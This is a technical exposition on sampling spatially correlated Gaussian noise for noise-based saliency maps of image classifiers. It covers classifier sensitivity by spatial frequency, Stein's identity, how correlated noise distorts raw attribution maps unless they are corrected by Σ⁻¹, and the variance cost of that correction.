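Blurring independent noise produces smooth noise without any matrix. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of s pixels gives a squared-exponential covariance with κ = 2s, so a blur of 1.5 pixels reproduces the example with κ = 3. Because this blur averages many independent values, it reduces the noise's standard deviation to 19% of the original, and the analyst must multiply the blurred noise by about 5.3 to restore it.

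A narrow blur correlates only nearby pixels. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to turn independent noise into noise that confuses a classifier. The network's layers originally processed each pixel separately. To allow correlated patterns that resemble rain or snow, the researchers let one layer combine blocks of 3 by 3 pixels. Pixels three or more apart then share no inputs, so they remain independent.

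To make cloud noise, the analyst shapes the spectrum of independent noise by transforming it into waves, dividing each wave's amplitude by its frequency f, and transforming back. This method assumes that the covariance depends only on the relative position of two pixels and that the 1/f rule holds at every scale. The formula leaves the average brightness undefined because its frequency is 0, so the analyst has to set it by hand, as with L.

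Estimating the covariance from a collection of photographs requires neither assumption, but the estimate has no inverse unless the number of photographs, N, exceeds p. For pictures of handwritten digits, it may have no inverse even with a huge collection, because some corner pixels are always black and have no variance. We can still draw the noise without an inverse. We subtract the average picture from each photograph, multiply each result by its own standard Gaussian number, add them up and divide by √N. The resulting noise has exactly the estimated covariance. This method avoids storing the p by p matrix, but it can only produce combinations of the N photographs.

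The crudest option is to draw one independent value per patch. Luo and colleagues treat blocks of 8 by 8 pixels as single features, which reduces a 224 by 224 picture to 784 features. With patches of this size, about 88% of pairs of adjacent pixels lie within a patch and have a correlation of 1, while the rest cross a patch border and have a correlation of 0. This noise can only give one sensitivity value per patch, but it greatly reduces the number of values to estimate. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (2024) describes the high variance of gradient estimates from noise on 224 by 224 colour pictures, and also uses blockwise computation.

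### Drawing the noise when p is large

The standard method factors the covariance matrix as Σ = CCᵀ, where C, the Cholesky factor, is zero above the diagonal. If ε is a vector of p independent standard Gaussian numbers, then Cε has covariance Σ. This works for any valid Σ, but the number of operations grows as p³ and the memory as p². Vono, Dobigeon and Chainais (2020), in *High-dimensional Gaussian sampling*, estimate that this takes 40 gigabytes of memory for 100,000 dimensions and 4 terabytes for a million.

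Sparse precision matrices require much less computation. If we number the pixels row by row, each pixel's neighbours are at most one picture width away in the list, so L + hI has nonzero entries only in a narrow band around the diagonal. We factor the precision matrix as CCᵀ and solve Cᵀz = ε for z. This method doesn't suit M because the 11ᵀ/p term fills in all the zeros.

Fourier methods avoid factoring the matrix. Vono and colleagues explain that the Fourier transform turns the covariance matrix into a list of p separate variances if the covariance depends only on relative position and opposite borders of the picture count as neighbours. The number of operations is then proportional to p log p. For M⁻¹ with ordinary borders, a cosine transform can be used instead. This method draws a standard Gaussian number for each cosine wave, divides every number except the constant wave's by √λ, and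 transforms back.

The table gives rough operation counts for a greyscale picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Method | One-off work | Work per draw | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesky factor of a full matrix | 42 trillion | 2.5 billion | 10 GB |
| Cholesky factor of a banded precision | 2.5 billion | 22 million | 90 MB |
| Fourier or cosine transform | almost none | a few million | about 1 MB |
| Blur of 1.5 pixels | almost none | a few million | about 1 MB |

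VGG-19, the network that Luo and colleagues explain, needs about 20 billion multiplications for one picture, so even the slowest method adds little computation to each run. That method's one-off factorisation takes about as much computation as a thousand runs of the network. Its memory use is inconvenient but manageable for greyscale pictures of a single size. For colour at full resolution, it rises to about 90 gigabytes, and the transform or the blur is clearly the better choice.

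### Matching the strength of two kinds of noise

The same σ can produce different amounts of noise under different covariance matrices. On a 224 by 224 picture, the average pixel variance is 1.19σ² with σ²M⁻¹ and nearly 4σ² with σ²M. Luo and colleagues' σ of about 0.02 therefore gives an inner pixel (or patch) a standard deviation of about 0.04. If σ were 0.02 for both M and the identity, the independent noise would have only about half the standard deviation of the correlated noise.

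The usual remedy is to give each kind of noise the same pixel variance. Tsuzurugi and Okada do this by mixing independent and correlated parts in shares of 1 − a and a, so changing a changes the correlation but keeps the variance at b². The mean squared distance between the original and noisy pictures also stays the same, because it depends only on the pixel variances. For noise with covariance M⁻¹, one can divide each pixel's noise by its standard deviation, which turns the covariance matrix into a correlation matrix. This slightly changes the original smoothness assumption, because the squared differences no longer all have equal weight.

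Even when smooth and independent noise have equal variances, the strength of smooth noise varies more from draw to draw. For independent noise on 50,176 pixels, the squared length of z has a standard deviation of about 0.6% of its mean. For smooth noise built from M⁻¹, the figure is about 19%, because a few broad waves contain much of the power. An experimenter can rescale every draw to the same length, but the noise is then no longer exactly Gaussian.

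### Colour channels and borders

A colour picture has three values per pixel, and L as defined so far connects neighbours only within one channel. Independent smooth noise in each channel produces coloured blotches, while identical noise in all three changes only brightness, so you can't tell from the output which channel mattered. As a compromise, you can draw three independent smooth fields and mix them to give a chosen correlation between channels. With a correlation of 0.9, about 93% of the variance goes into shared brightness and the rest into colour. Luo and colleagues avoid the choice by estimating a separate map for each channel and adding the absolute values. They used 10,000 evaluations per channel for one set of illustrations.

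These methods all distort the noise at the picture's borders. Under M⁻¹, border pixels vary more because they have fewer neighbours constraining them. In the row of four, the end pixels have a variance of 1.125 and the middle pixels 0.625. Blurring with zeros outside the picture lowers the variance to roughly half along an edge and a quarter in a corner, because part of the blur covers those zeros. Fourier methods give every pixel the same variance but make the left edge correlate with the right one. For blurs and Fourier methods, drawing the noise on a larger canvas and cutting out the middle largely solves the problem with little extra computation.

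### Clipping to the valid range

Gaussian noise has no limits, so adding it can push pixel values outside their allowed range. Programs commonly clip such values to the nearest limit. For a pixel that is already pure white, clipping removes every upward change, so the noise has a mean of −0.4σ instead of zero and a variance of only 34% of σ². The LEG formula assumes a mean of zero and a known Σ. Clipping violates both assumptions, most severely in skies, snow and the black background of handwritten digits.

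In bright or dark areas, clipping weakens negative correlations between pixels more than positive ones. If the noise at two neighbouring white pixels has a correlation of 0.9, clipping reduces it only to 0.87. A correlation of −0.9 shrinks to −0.45, because when the noise should brighten one pixel and darken the other, clipping removes the brightening and leaves only the darkening. Clipping therefore weakens the correlation in checkerboard noise much more than in smooth noise, so a comparison between the two can be unfair even if their variances matched before clipping.

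Rusak and colleagues clip their pictures to the range from 0 to 1 and scale the noise so that it has the intended length after clipping. This corrects the overall strength of the noise but not the changes that clipping makes to its mean and correlations. Discarding every draw that leaves the range is impractical with 50,000 pixels, because nearly all draws put at least one pixel outside it. Leaving the values unclipped keeps the noise Gaussian, and most networks can process the resulting pictures, but a camera could not produce them.

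Luo, Barut and Jin, in *Supplementary Materials for Statistically Consistent Saliency Estimation*, reduced the range of pixel intensities in their digit examples by 20% so that the noise would stay Gaussian. If they split this margin evenly between the dark and bright ends, and measured their noise level of 0.01 as a fraction of the full range, the noise at an inner pixel would have to exceed five standard deviations to reach either end of the full range. The resulting saliency map describes the classifier's behaviour around a slightly greyer version of the digit.

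## Do classifiers respond differently to smooth and to independent noise?

Two kinds of noise with the same variance at each pixel can change a classifier's score by very different amounts, depending on how the noise is correlated across pixels and which patterns the classifier responds to. Noise probes measure sensitivity only through changes in the score, so the size of those changes matters even before a map is made.

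### The variance of the score

For weak noise the change in the score is approximately ∇fᵀz, where ∇f is the gradient at x₀. The noise has mean zero, so the average change is zero and the variance is

Var[f(x₀ + z)] ≈ E[(∇fᵀz)²] = ∇fᵀE[zzᵀ]∇f = ∇fᵀΣ∇f.

The last expression is a sum over all pairs of pixels, where each term is the product of the pixels' two partial derivatives and the covariance of their noise. With independent noise, only the terms that pair a pixel with itself are nonzero, which gives the earlier rule of σ² times the squared length of the gradient. Positive correlation between two pixels raises the variance when their derivatives have the same sign and lowers it when the signs differ. If the score depends on a single pixel, correlation does not change the variance.

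Suppose a score equals the average brightness of a block of 20 by 20 pixels. Independent noise with standard deviation σ moves this score by 0.05σ, because the 400 independent errors mostly cancel. Smooth noise with the squared-exponential kernel and κ = 3 moves it by 0.24σ, nearly five times as far. If the score is instead the difference between two neighbouring pixels, smooth noise has the smaller effect, as in the two-pixel example, and moves the score about a third as far as independent noise does.

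The formula also explains why weak noise barely changes confident predictions. If the score is a class probability q, its gradient is q(1 − q) times the gradient of the log-odds. That factor is 0.25 at q = 0.5 and about 0.01 at q = 0.99, so the probability responds about 25 times less at q = 0.99 even if the log-odds respond equally. When the gradient is close to zero, most of the response may come from the curvature of f, which the formula leaves out.

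### Frequency by frequency

Noise is stationary if its covariance depends only on the relative position of two pixels. If opposite borders also count as neighbours, such noise is a sum of waves with uncorrelated amplitudes, and the power S(k) is the variance of the amplitude of wave k. Let ĝ(k) be the Fourier transform of the gradient, scaled so that it preserves length. It gives the rate at which the score changes with the amplitude of wave k. Uncorrelated contributions add their variances, so

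∇fᵀΣ∇f = sum over all waves k of S(k)|ĝ(k)|².

Each frequency k contributes the noise's power S(k) times the gradient's power at that frequency. The average of S(k) over all frequencies is the pixel variance, so fixing the pixel variance fixes the noise's total power but not how it is distributed across frequencies.

The table applies this to a greyscale picture of 224 by 224 pixels and gives the variance of the score relative to its variance under independent noise. Each row assumes that the score responds only to one wave of vertical stripes. The smooth noise has covariance M⁻¹ and the checkerboard noise has covariance M, both rescaled to the same average pixel variance as the independent noise.

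| Cycles across the picture | Independent | Smooth | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 22 | 0.01 |
| 14 | 1 | 5.5 | 0.04 |
| 28 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| 56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 112 | 1 | 0.21 | 1.0 |

Smooth noise produces a larger response than independent noise below about 34 cycles, and a smaller one above that. A real gradient contains many waves, so the overall ratio depends on its spectrum. If the gradient's power were the same at every frequency, all three kinds of noise would produce the same variance.

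Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured this spectrum in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*. For 1,000 validation images per dataset, they computed the gradient of the training loss, averaged it over the colour channels, took its Fourier transform, and recorded the share of the power at each distance from zero frequency. The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, so its gradient is a rescaled version of the probability's gradient and has the same power shares.

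Whether a classifier reacts more to smooth noise depends on its architecture and training data. Most networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were sensitive across a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle. Inception v3 was more sensitive to low frequencies, and a vision transformer, which splits the picture into patches and relates them to one another, to middle and high ones. Networks trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 were most sensitive at high frequencies, and those trained on photographs of house numbers at low ones.

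### Noise at a single frequency

The formula holds for weak noise and needs the gradient. A more direct test is to add noise of a chosen frequency and count the errors. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) did this in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They added one wave at a time to each test picture, with a fixed norm and a random sign in each colour channel, and plotted the error rate for each wave in a heat map. They tested a Wide ResNet on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and a ResNet-50 on the whole ImageNet validation set.

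Both ordinary networks made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, where the map covered waves of up to 31 cycles in each direction, some waves of length 15.7 cut accuracy from 76% to below 30%. That length corresponds to a typical change of 4% of the pixel range if it covers all three colour channels, or 7% if it covers just one. Under independent Gaussian noise, the same kind of network averaged 45% accuracy over five strengths, which run from 8 to 38% of the range according to Rusak and colleagues. A wave at one of the damaging frequencies therefore reduces accuracy more than considerably stronger independent noise.

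Yin and colleagues also filtered Gaussian noise to a band of frequencies and rescaled every draw to the same length, which is closer to comparing smooth with independent noise. They compared the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one trained on pictures with independent noise and one trained on adversarial perturbations, small changes computed to fool the network. When the noise contained only waves of at most one cycle across the picture, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two, but it did far worse than both with high-frequency noise. Training on independent noise had shifted the network's weakness to low frequencies.

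However, the ordinary network did well only on a narrow range of noise, the broadest waves. On a 32 by 32 picture, noise with a 1/f² spectrum has about 29% of its power in those waves and the rest in waves that did cause errors. The fact that very broad shading hardly disturbs such a network therefore doesn't show that smooth noise in general is harmless to it.

Yin and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network on Gaussian noise with the average spectrum of artificial fog. Its accuracy on foggy pictures fell, from 74% to 46% at the most severe level. The noise matched fog's average power at every frequency but lacked its other structure, just as noise with the spectrum of photographs has no edges. The variance formula depends only on Σ because it is a first-order approximation. The rest of the distribution also affects how a network responds to strong perturbations and what it learns from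 them.

### Striped noise and random pixels

Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019), in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, compared a correlated pattern with noise drawn separately for each pixel. Gabor noise consists of many copies of a small striped patch scattered at random. Here, all the stripes in a pattern had the same width and direction. They drew 1,000 patterns with random settings and added each to 5,000 ImageNet pictures, changing no pixel by more than 12 of 256 grey levels. They also made 1,000 patterns in which every value independently went up or down by exactly 12. The table gives medians over the patterns. The last two columns show the largest change in any class's output, averaged over the pictures, in percentage points.

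| Network | Labels changed, Gabor | Labels changed, random | Output change, Gabor | Output change, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 34.9% | 13.2% | 31.8 | 11.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 46.8% | 25.8% | 37.7 | 19.3 |
| VGG-19 | 55.5% | 21.0% | 39.1 | 13.9 |

The gap would probably be larger at equal pixel variance. The random patterns change every value by the maximum allowed, which gives them twice the variance of a sine wave that just touches the limit. However, some of the extra response may come from correlation between colours rather than between neighbouring pixels. The formula for the Gabor pattern is the same for every channel, so the pattern presumably changes all three together, while the random patterns change each one independently.

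ResNet-50 was more sensitive than VGG-19 to random pixels but less sensitive to Gabor noise, so a single sensitivity score can't rank networks. The variance formula predicts this if the networks' gradients have different spectra.

### People and networks under the same noise

*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason why independent noise can disturb a network even though it looks like harmless grain to a person. The researchers had 14 people and 76 networks sort 1,100 greyscale ImageNet pictures into 16 categories. The pictures contained either no noise or Gaussian noise restricted to one of seven octave-wide spatial-frequency bands, at one of four strengths. At each strength, the total noise power was the same in every band, so the test compared responses to different bands at a fixed pixel variance.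 For each band, the researchers found the strength at which accuracy fell to 50%, then fitted a bell curve to the results.

For people, the curve was 1.00 octave wide, and noise typically interfered most at around 28 to 56 cycles across the picture. For networks, the width ranged from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The networks failed under noise at low and high frequencies that people could ignore. Most of the power of independent noise lies above 56 cycles, outside the band that affects people most. People therefore can't reliably judge how strongly a network will react to a noisy picture by how mild the noise looks.

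Subramanian and colleagues reduced the pictures' contrast to 20% to avoid clipping under strong noise. Most of the networks had never trained on such low-contrast pictures. When the researchers left out the usual rescaling of the input, only 20 of the 76 networks scored above 50% even without noise. The fitted widths describe behaviour on low-contrast pictures and may differ at full contrast.

### The covariance of adversarial perturbations

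Adversarial perturbations provide indirect evidence about gradients, since the usual algorithms find these perturbations by following the gradient. In *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization*, Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2018) trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, used three algorithms to compute perturbations for every test image, and estimated the perturbations' covariance matrices. The correlation between pixels fell off with distance much faster in the perturbations than in the images. They concluded that such a network gives too much weight to low-level local patterns and too little to patterns that span the image.

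Short-range correlation in pixel space means a fairly flat spectrum in frequency space. Yin and colleagues found such a spectrum in the adversarial perturbations of their ordinary CIFAR-10 network, while adversarial training moved the power towards low frequencies. If C is the average of ∇f∇fᵀ over many pictures, the average variance of the score is the sum of ΣᵢⱼCᵢⱼ over all pairs of pixels. For uncorrelated gradients, C is a multiple of the identity matrix and only the pixel variance matters. Where the remaining short-range correlation is positive, it increases the response to smooth noise relative to independent noise. Smooth and independent noise of equal variance might well produce similar average responses in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, even though the responses differ on individual pictures.

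Roth and colleagues also arrived at the variance formula from a different direction. They asked how much Gaussian or other zero-mean noise lowers the logarithm of the correct class's probability. For weak noise, and a classifier close to the best possible one, they derived an expected drop of

½ ∇(log q)ᵀΣ∇(log q),

which is half the variance of that logarithm. They used this expression as a penalty during training, so that the network would learn to be insensitive to noise with covariance Σ.

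They then tested the penalty with smooth Gaussian noise whose correlation decays exponentially with distance. Each test picture received 100 draws of noise and counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all of them. At a correlation length of about 16 pixels, the penalty with the correlated Σ gave an accuracy more than 25% higher than a penalty on the plain length of the gradient (Σ = I). When the noise had the covariance of the CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy was 65.8% for the matched penalty, 48.7% for the plain one and 46.5% for ordinary training. Reducing the response to independent noise evidently did little to reduce the response to smooth noise. However, the worst of 100 draws reflects the extremes of the response more than its variance, so these accuracies can't be converted into values of ∇fᵀΣ∇f.

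### Training with and without spatial correlation

Correlation between immediate neighbours seems to matter less than these long-range results suggest. Rusak and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks against their noise generators, one with independent pixels and one with the 3 by 3 blocks. They tested the networks on ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet pictures with 15 artificial corruptions such as blur, snow and sensor noise. Training with the independent generator raised accuracy from 39.2% to 51.1%, and training with the correlated one raised it to 50.4%. On the corruptions that are not noise, accuracy was 42.3% without the training, 47.7% with independent noise and 47.0% with correlated noise. Correlated noise did better on snow, which Rusak and colleagues attribute to the snow-like patterns its generator could produce.

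Before that training, the median length of noise needed to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 was 39.0 for independent Gaussian noise, about the length of noise with σ = 0.1, and 16.2 for the learned noise. The learned noise needed less than half the length even though its pixels were also independent. Its generator could produce a non-Gaussian distribution and correlate the three colours within a pixel, so spatial correlation is only one of several ways to make noise of a given strength more disruptive.

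### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Most of the networks in these experiments date from before 2022, and the evidence on vision transformers is mixed. *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (2022) filtered random noise by frequency and found that a vision transformer lost accuracy mainly under low-frequency noise and a ResNet under high-frequency noise. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found transformers more resistant than convolutional networks to high-frequency adversarial perturbations. Adding convolutional blocks to a transformer weakened this resistance. Krishnamachari and colleagues, however, found middle and high frequencies in the transformer's gradient. These results may be compatible, because the gradient describes infinitesimal changes to a clean picture and the accuracy tests used larger ones. The accuracy tests are probably the better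 guide for a noise probe of moderate strength.

Vision-language models take a picture and a text together. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) calculated how much weight the models give to each band of spatial frequencies in the picture. The highest band had only 3 to 5% of the weight in every run, regardless of the model's size or task, and high-frequency perturbations had the smallest effect in three of four runs. If this holds more widely, much of the power in independent noise is at frequencies to which these models hardly respond.

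The same paper reports that a mismatch in how the code ordered the frequencies made the function LowBandNoise add high-frequency noise and HighBandNoise add low-frequency noise. The error did not reverse the conclusions, because the analysis relied on the measured spectrum of each perturbation instead of the function's name. An analyst who wants smooth noise should likewise check the spectrum of a few draws, or at least the correlation between neighbouring pixels.

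Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, added Gaussian noise to the second layer of a small network that classifies pictures of clothing, then retrained the later layers. One version of the noise had the full covariance of the changes that a given attack or corruption causes in that layer, and the other was independent with the same average variance. Under a strong adversarial attack, accuracy was 55% with the correlated noise and 24% with the independent noise. Under motion blur, it was 64% and 29%. Covariance clearly made a difference at fixed variance, but the result doesn't carry over directly to pixel noise around a single picture, because the correlated noise was not designed to be spatially smooth and the network had adapted to the noise.

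### From robustness to a noise probe

These experiments all measure accuracy, robustness or overall sensitivity, and none tests an attribution map. Accuracy changes only when the top label changes, but a probe records the score itself, so it could provide information even when the label stays the same. In Co and colleagues' experiment with VGG-19, the median picture kept its label under almost every random pattern, yet the network's outputs for it still changed by an average of 10.3 percentage points.

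The total response also contains no information about location. Moving a gradient sideways changes the phases of its waves but not their power, so stationary noise produces the same variance whether the gradient lies over a cow on the left or over grass on the right. A network's strong response to smooth noise therefore doesn't show that smooth noise would produce the better map.

The size of the classifier's response helps the analyst set the strength of the noise. With 100 runs, the analyst can estimate the standard deviation of the score changes to within about 7% if those changes are roughly Gaussian. If smooth noise moves the score five times as far as independent noise with the same σ, the linear approximation may fail for smooth noise but still hold for independent noise. A comparison at equal pixel variance would then mix the effect of correlation with the effect of a larger neighbourhood.

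A larger response doesn't by itself make the estimate more accurate. Most classifiers return the same score every time for the same picture, so there is no measurement error to hide a small response, and the random error of the regression grows with the changes in the score. A larger response does help when a service rounds its output. If the service reports probabilities to two decimal places, noise that moves the probability by 0.001 will usually appear to have no effect, and an analyst may wrongly conclude that the classifier is insensitive to it.

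## What does correlated noise change in the attribution map?

When the noise is correlated, the average product of noise and score change can credit one pixel with another's effect. In the earlier two-pixel example, it gave (3, 2.7) instead of (3, 0). An identity from statistics gives the exact amount of credit wrongly assigned.

### Stein's identity

For Gaussian noise z with mean zero and covariance Σ,

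E[f(x₀ + z)z] = Σ E[∇f(x₀ + z)].

The left side can be computed from scores alone, and the right side is the smoothed gradient multiplied by Σ. This equality is Stein's lemma.

Take a picture with one pixel. The Gaussian density φ has the derivative φ′(z) = −(z/σ²)φ(z), so zφ(z) = −σ²φ′(z), and

E[f(x₀ + z)z] = ∫ f(x₀ + z)zφ(z)dz = −σ² ∫ f(x₀ + z)φ′(z)dz.

Integration by parts moves the derivative from φ to f and reverses the sign, which gives

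σ² ∫ f′(x₀ + z)φ(z)dz = σ² E[f′(x₀ + z)].

With p pixels the density satisfies zφ(z) = −Σ∇φ(z), and the same step gives the full identity.

Integration by parts works only if f(x₀ + z)φ(z) goes to zero as z grows. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* states this condition for a similar proof. The condition holds when f is a probability, because f never exceeds 1. It also holds when f is a logit from an ordinary network of piecewise-linear units such as ReLUs, because f then grows at most linearly with the input and the Gaussian density falls much faster.

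Agarwal and colleagues require that the partial derivatives exist almost everywhere and have a finite average size. As stated, this condition is too weak because it allows jumps. Suppose a service returns only its top label, so that f is 0 for a dark pixel and 1 for a bright one, with the jump at x₀. The derivative is zero everywhere else, so the right side of the identity is zero, but the left side is 0.4σ. The function must also be continuous (strictly, absolutely continuous along almost every line parallel to an axis), though it can have kinks. For a function with jumps, Σ⁻¹E[f(x₀ + z)z] is still the gradient of the blurred function, so regressing the labels on the noise gives a meaningful map, while averaging gradients would give only zeros.

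Since the noise has mean zero, subtracting the constant f(x₀) from the score doesn't change the average on the left. Multiplying both sides by Σ⁻¹ then turns the left side into the LEG formula and leaves the smoothed gradient on the right, the equality Agarwal and colleagues proved. It holds for any classifier that meets the conditions, linear or not, whereas Luo and colleagues note it only for an f that is linear around x₀. *GLIME* (2023), a generalisation of LIME, uses the identity only for independent noise.

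The noise has to be Gaussian for the regression slope to equal the average derivative in general. For f(x) = x³ at x₀ = 0 and noise of variance 1, both are 3 if the noise is Gaussian, but if it is uniform, the slope is 1.8 and the average derivative is still 3.

### Raw and corrected maps of four pixels

Leaving out Σ⁻¹ gives the raw covariance map, Σ times the smoothed gradient. Each value in the map is a sum of the smoothed gradient over the whole image, weighted by the noise covariances.

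This example uses the same row of four pixels and a classifier whose score is the sum of the middle two. Its weights are w = (0, 1, 1, 0), and its gradient equals w at every input. The smooth noise has covariance M⁻¹ and the checkerboard noise has covariance M.

| Noise | Raw covariance map | Corrected map |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Smooth | (0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
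| Checkerboard | (−0.5, 1.5, 1.5, −0.5) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

The first pixel has no effect on the score, but correlated noise gives it a nonzero attribution. Under smooth noise, its covariance is 0.375 with the second pixel and −0.125 with the third, so its raw attribution is 0.375 − 0.125 = 0.25. Under checkerboard noise, the two covariances are −0.75 and 0.25, so its raw attribution is −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5, and the pixel appears to lower the score.

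All three raw maps add up to 2, so the noise has only changed how the attribution is distributed among pixels. Their total variation is 2 for independent noise, 1 for smooth noise and 4 for checkerboard noise. The smooth map's breadth comes from the noise, but someone who compared the raw maps by eye might well prefer that map and conclude that the classifier relies on a broad area.

The distortion is worse if the classifier responds to an edge. With weights (0, 1, −1, 0), smooth noise gives the raw map (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), where the two end pixels look as important as the two the classifier uses. Checkerboard noise gives (−1, 3, −3, 1). The correction restores (0, 1, −1, 0) in both cases.

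### Raw maps of whole pictures

On a full image, the distortion can be mistaken for a property of the classifier. Suppose the score is the sum of the pixels in a 20 by 20 block. With checkerboard noise of covariance M, the raw value at a pixel is four times its own weight minus the weights of its four neighbours, plus a small constant. These terms nearly cancel in the block's interior, so the raw map is close to 0 there. It is about 1 along the edges, 2 at the corners and −1 just outside the block. The map looks like an outline drawing, and a reader could easily conclude that the classifier responds to the object's contour, though it weights every pixel in the block equally.

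Smooth noise with the squared-exponential kernel and κ = 3 has the opposite effect. Its raw map is the smoothed gradient blurred by a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2.1 pixels, so a single sensitive pixel appears as a spot several pixels wide.

A raw map can contain only patterns that the noise contains. If the noise is made by mixing N photographs, the map is a mixture of those photographs (each minus the average picture), whatever the classifier does. Such a map could look convincingly natural even for a network with random weights.

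Dividing each number in the raw map by the noise variance at that pixel gives the expected rise in the score when the pixel brightens by one unit and the other pixels change with it as they usually do under the noise. For the smooth noise in the table, this is 1.2 for the middle pixels and 0.22 for the end pixels. An analyst whose noise imitates natural changes may want these numbers. But they depend on both the classifier and the noise, so a caption that calls them the classifier's sensitivity is wrong.

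This problem arises when someone uses correlated noise in a formula meant for independent noise. For instance, *Forward Learning* simplifies its estimate for independent Gaussian noise to the average of the score times the noise, divided by σ². With correlated noise, the program would still run and return a plausible picture. Methods that average gradients avoid the problem because they never multiply a score by the noise.

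### Different neighbourhoods, different maps

For a linear classifier, the corrected map is the same under all Gaussian noise. For a nonlinear classifier, it can change with the noise covariance Σ, because each kind of noise averages the gradient over a different set of noisy images.

This doesn't happen with every nonlinear classifier. If the score depends on a single weighted sum of the pixels, f(x) = h(wᵀx), then the gradient is h′(wᵀx)w. Any average of these gradients is a multiple of w, so the noise can change only the overall scale of the map. If f is quadratic, the gradient changes linearly with the image, and its average over any zero-mean noise is the plain gradient at x₀. The shape of the map can therefore change only if f depends on more than one weighted sum of the pixels and is not quadratic.

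Two pixels are enough for an example. Let x₀ = (0, 0) and

f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) + max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1).

The first term responds when the pair is bright and the second when the first pixel is much brighter than the second. The gradient of the first term is (1, 1) when that term is active, and the gradient of the second is (1, −1). The smoothed gradient is therefore the probability of a bright pair times (1, 1), plus the probability of a strong edge times (1, −1). With noise of variance 1 at each pixel:

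| Correlation | Chance of a bright pair | Chance of a strong edge | Corrected map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30.4% | 1.3% | (0.32, 0.29) |
| 0 | 24.0% | 24.0% | (0.48, 0) |
| −0.9 | 1.3% | 30.4% | (0.32, −0.29) |

Brightening the second pixel raises the score on average under smooth noise, lowers it under checkerboard noise and has no average effect under independent noise. All three maps are correct, and more runs would not bring them closer together. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that changing Σ changes the quantity their method estimates.

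Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, expand the smoothed gradient for independent noise. It equals the plain gradient plus higher derivatives of f, weighted by powers of σ. If we extend the expansion to correlated noise, its first new term is

½ × the sum over all pairs j, k of Σⱼₖ ∂²(∇f)/∂xⱼ∂xₖ.

Independent noise keeps only the terms in which j and k are the same pixel, while correlated noise adds the terms that measure how two different pixels jointly alter the gradient.

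The series that Seo and colleagues present is the expansion of a Gaussian blur of the gradient, so it doesn't support their conclusion that SmoothGrad doesn't smooth the gradient. The series also requires a smooth f, and they concede that networks with kinks are only piecewise differentiable. In the two-pixel example, every derivative at x₀ is zero, so the series gives a blank map, while the true smoothed gradient under independent noise is (0.48, 0).

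### Fine ripples under smooth noise

Noise can average out a fluctuation in the gradient only if it changes the image enough along the direction in which the gradient fluctuates. Smooth, spatially correlated noise changes the image very little along the directions of fine patterns, so it leaves most of the gradient's fluctuations along those directions in the attribution map.

Suppose that the score rises by 1 per unit as a pattern of alternating light and dark columns grows stronger, plus the ripple from the one-pixel example, 0.1 sin(50t), where t is the distance moved. Independent noise with a pixel standard deviation of 0.1 reduces the slope from 6 at x₀ to an average of 1.00002. Smooth noise with covariance M⁻¹, rescaled to the same average pixel variance on a picture 224 pixels wide, has a standard deviation of only 0.046 in this direction, and the average slope is 1.36. A map made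 with smooth noise may therefore keep some of the speckle that SmoothGrad was designed to remove. How much speckle remains depends on how many such ripples real networks have along fine patterns, which can't be determined from this example.

Agarwal and colleagues' result on robustness supports the same conclusion. For independent noise, they prove a limit on how much the smoothed gradient can differ between two similar pictures. The limit is proportional to the largest gradient divided by σ. (Their constant of ½ is too small, because for f(x) = |x| the smoothed gradient changes at a rate of 0.8/σ near zero.) With correlated noise, the noise's standard deviation in the direction of the change replaces σ. For the alternating columns, smooth noise raises the limit by a factor of about 2.2.

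### The cost of the correction

The maps described so far are averages over infinitely many runs. An estimate from n runs has a random error, and the correction affects the size of that error.

For a linear classifier the change in the score is wᵀz, and each run contributes Σ⁻¹(wᵀz)z to the average. The fourth moments of a Gaussian give

E[(wᵀz)²zzᵀ] = (wᵀΣw)Σ + 2ΣwwᵀΣ.

Subtracting ΣwwᵀΣ, the product of the means, leaves the covariance of (wᵀz)z. Multiplying that by Σ⁻¹ on both sides and dividing by n gives

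Cov(ĝ) = [(wᵀΣw)Σ⁻¹ + wwᵀ]/n.

The total variance is the sum of the diagonal entries, which is also the expected squared distance between the estimated map and w. For the weights (0, 1, 1, 0):

| Noise | Variance of the score, wᵀΣw | Sum of the diagonal of Σ⁻¹ | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 4 | 10/n |
| Smooth | 1.5 | 7 | 12.5/n |
| Checkerboard | 3 | 3.5 | 12.5/n |

Either kind of correlated noise needs 125 runs to match the accuracy of 100 runs with independent noise. The strength of the noise makes no difference for a linear classifier, because doubling the noise covariance Σ halves Σ⁻¹, but it does matter for a nonlinear one, because stronger noise makes the estimate depend more on the classifier's curvature.

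All of the randomness comes from the draws, where the correlations between pixels differ slightly from Σ by chance. Least squares uses the actual correlations in the draws and would recover these four weights exactly from four runs, but it always needs at least p runs.
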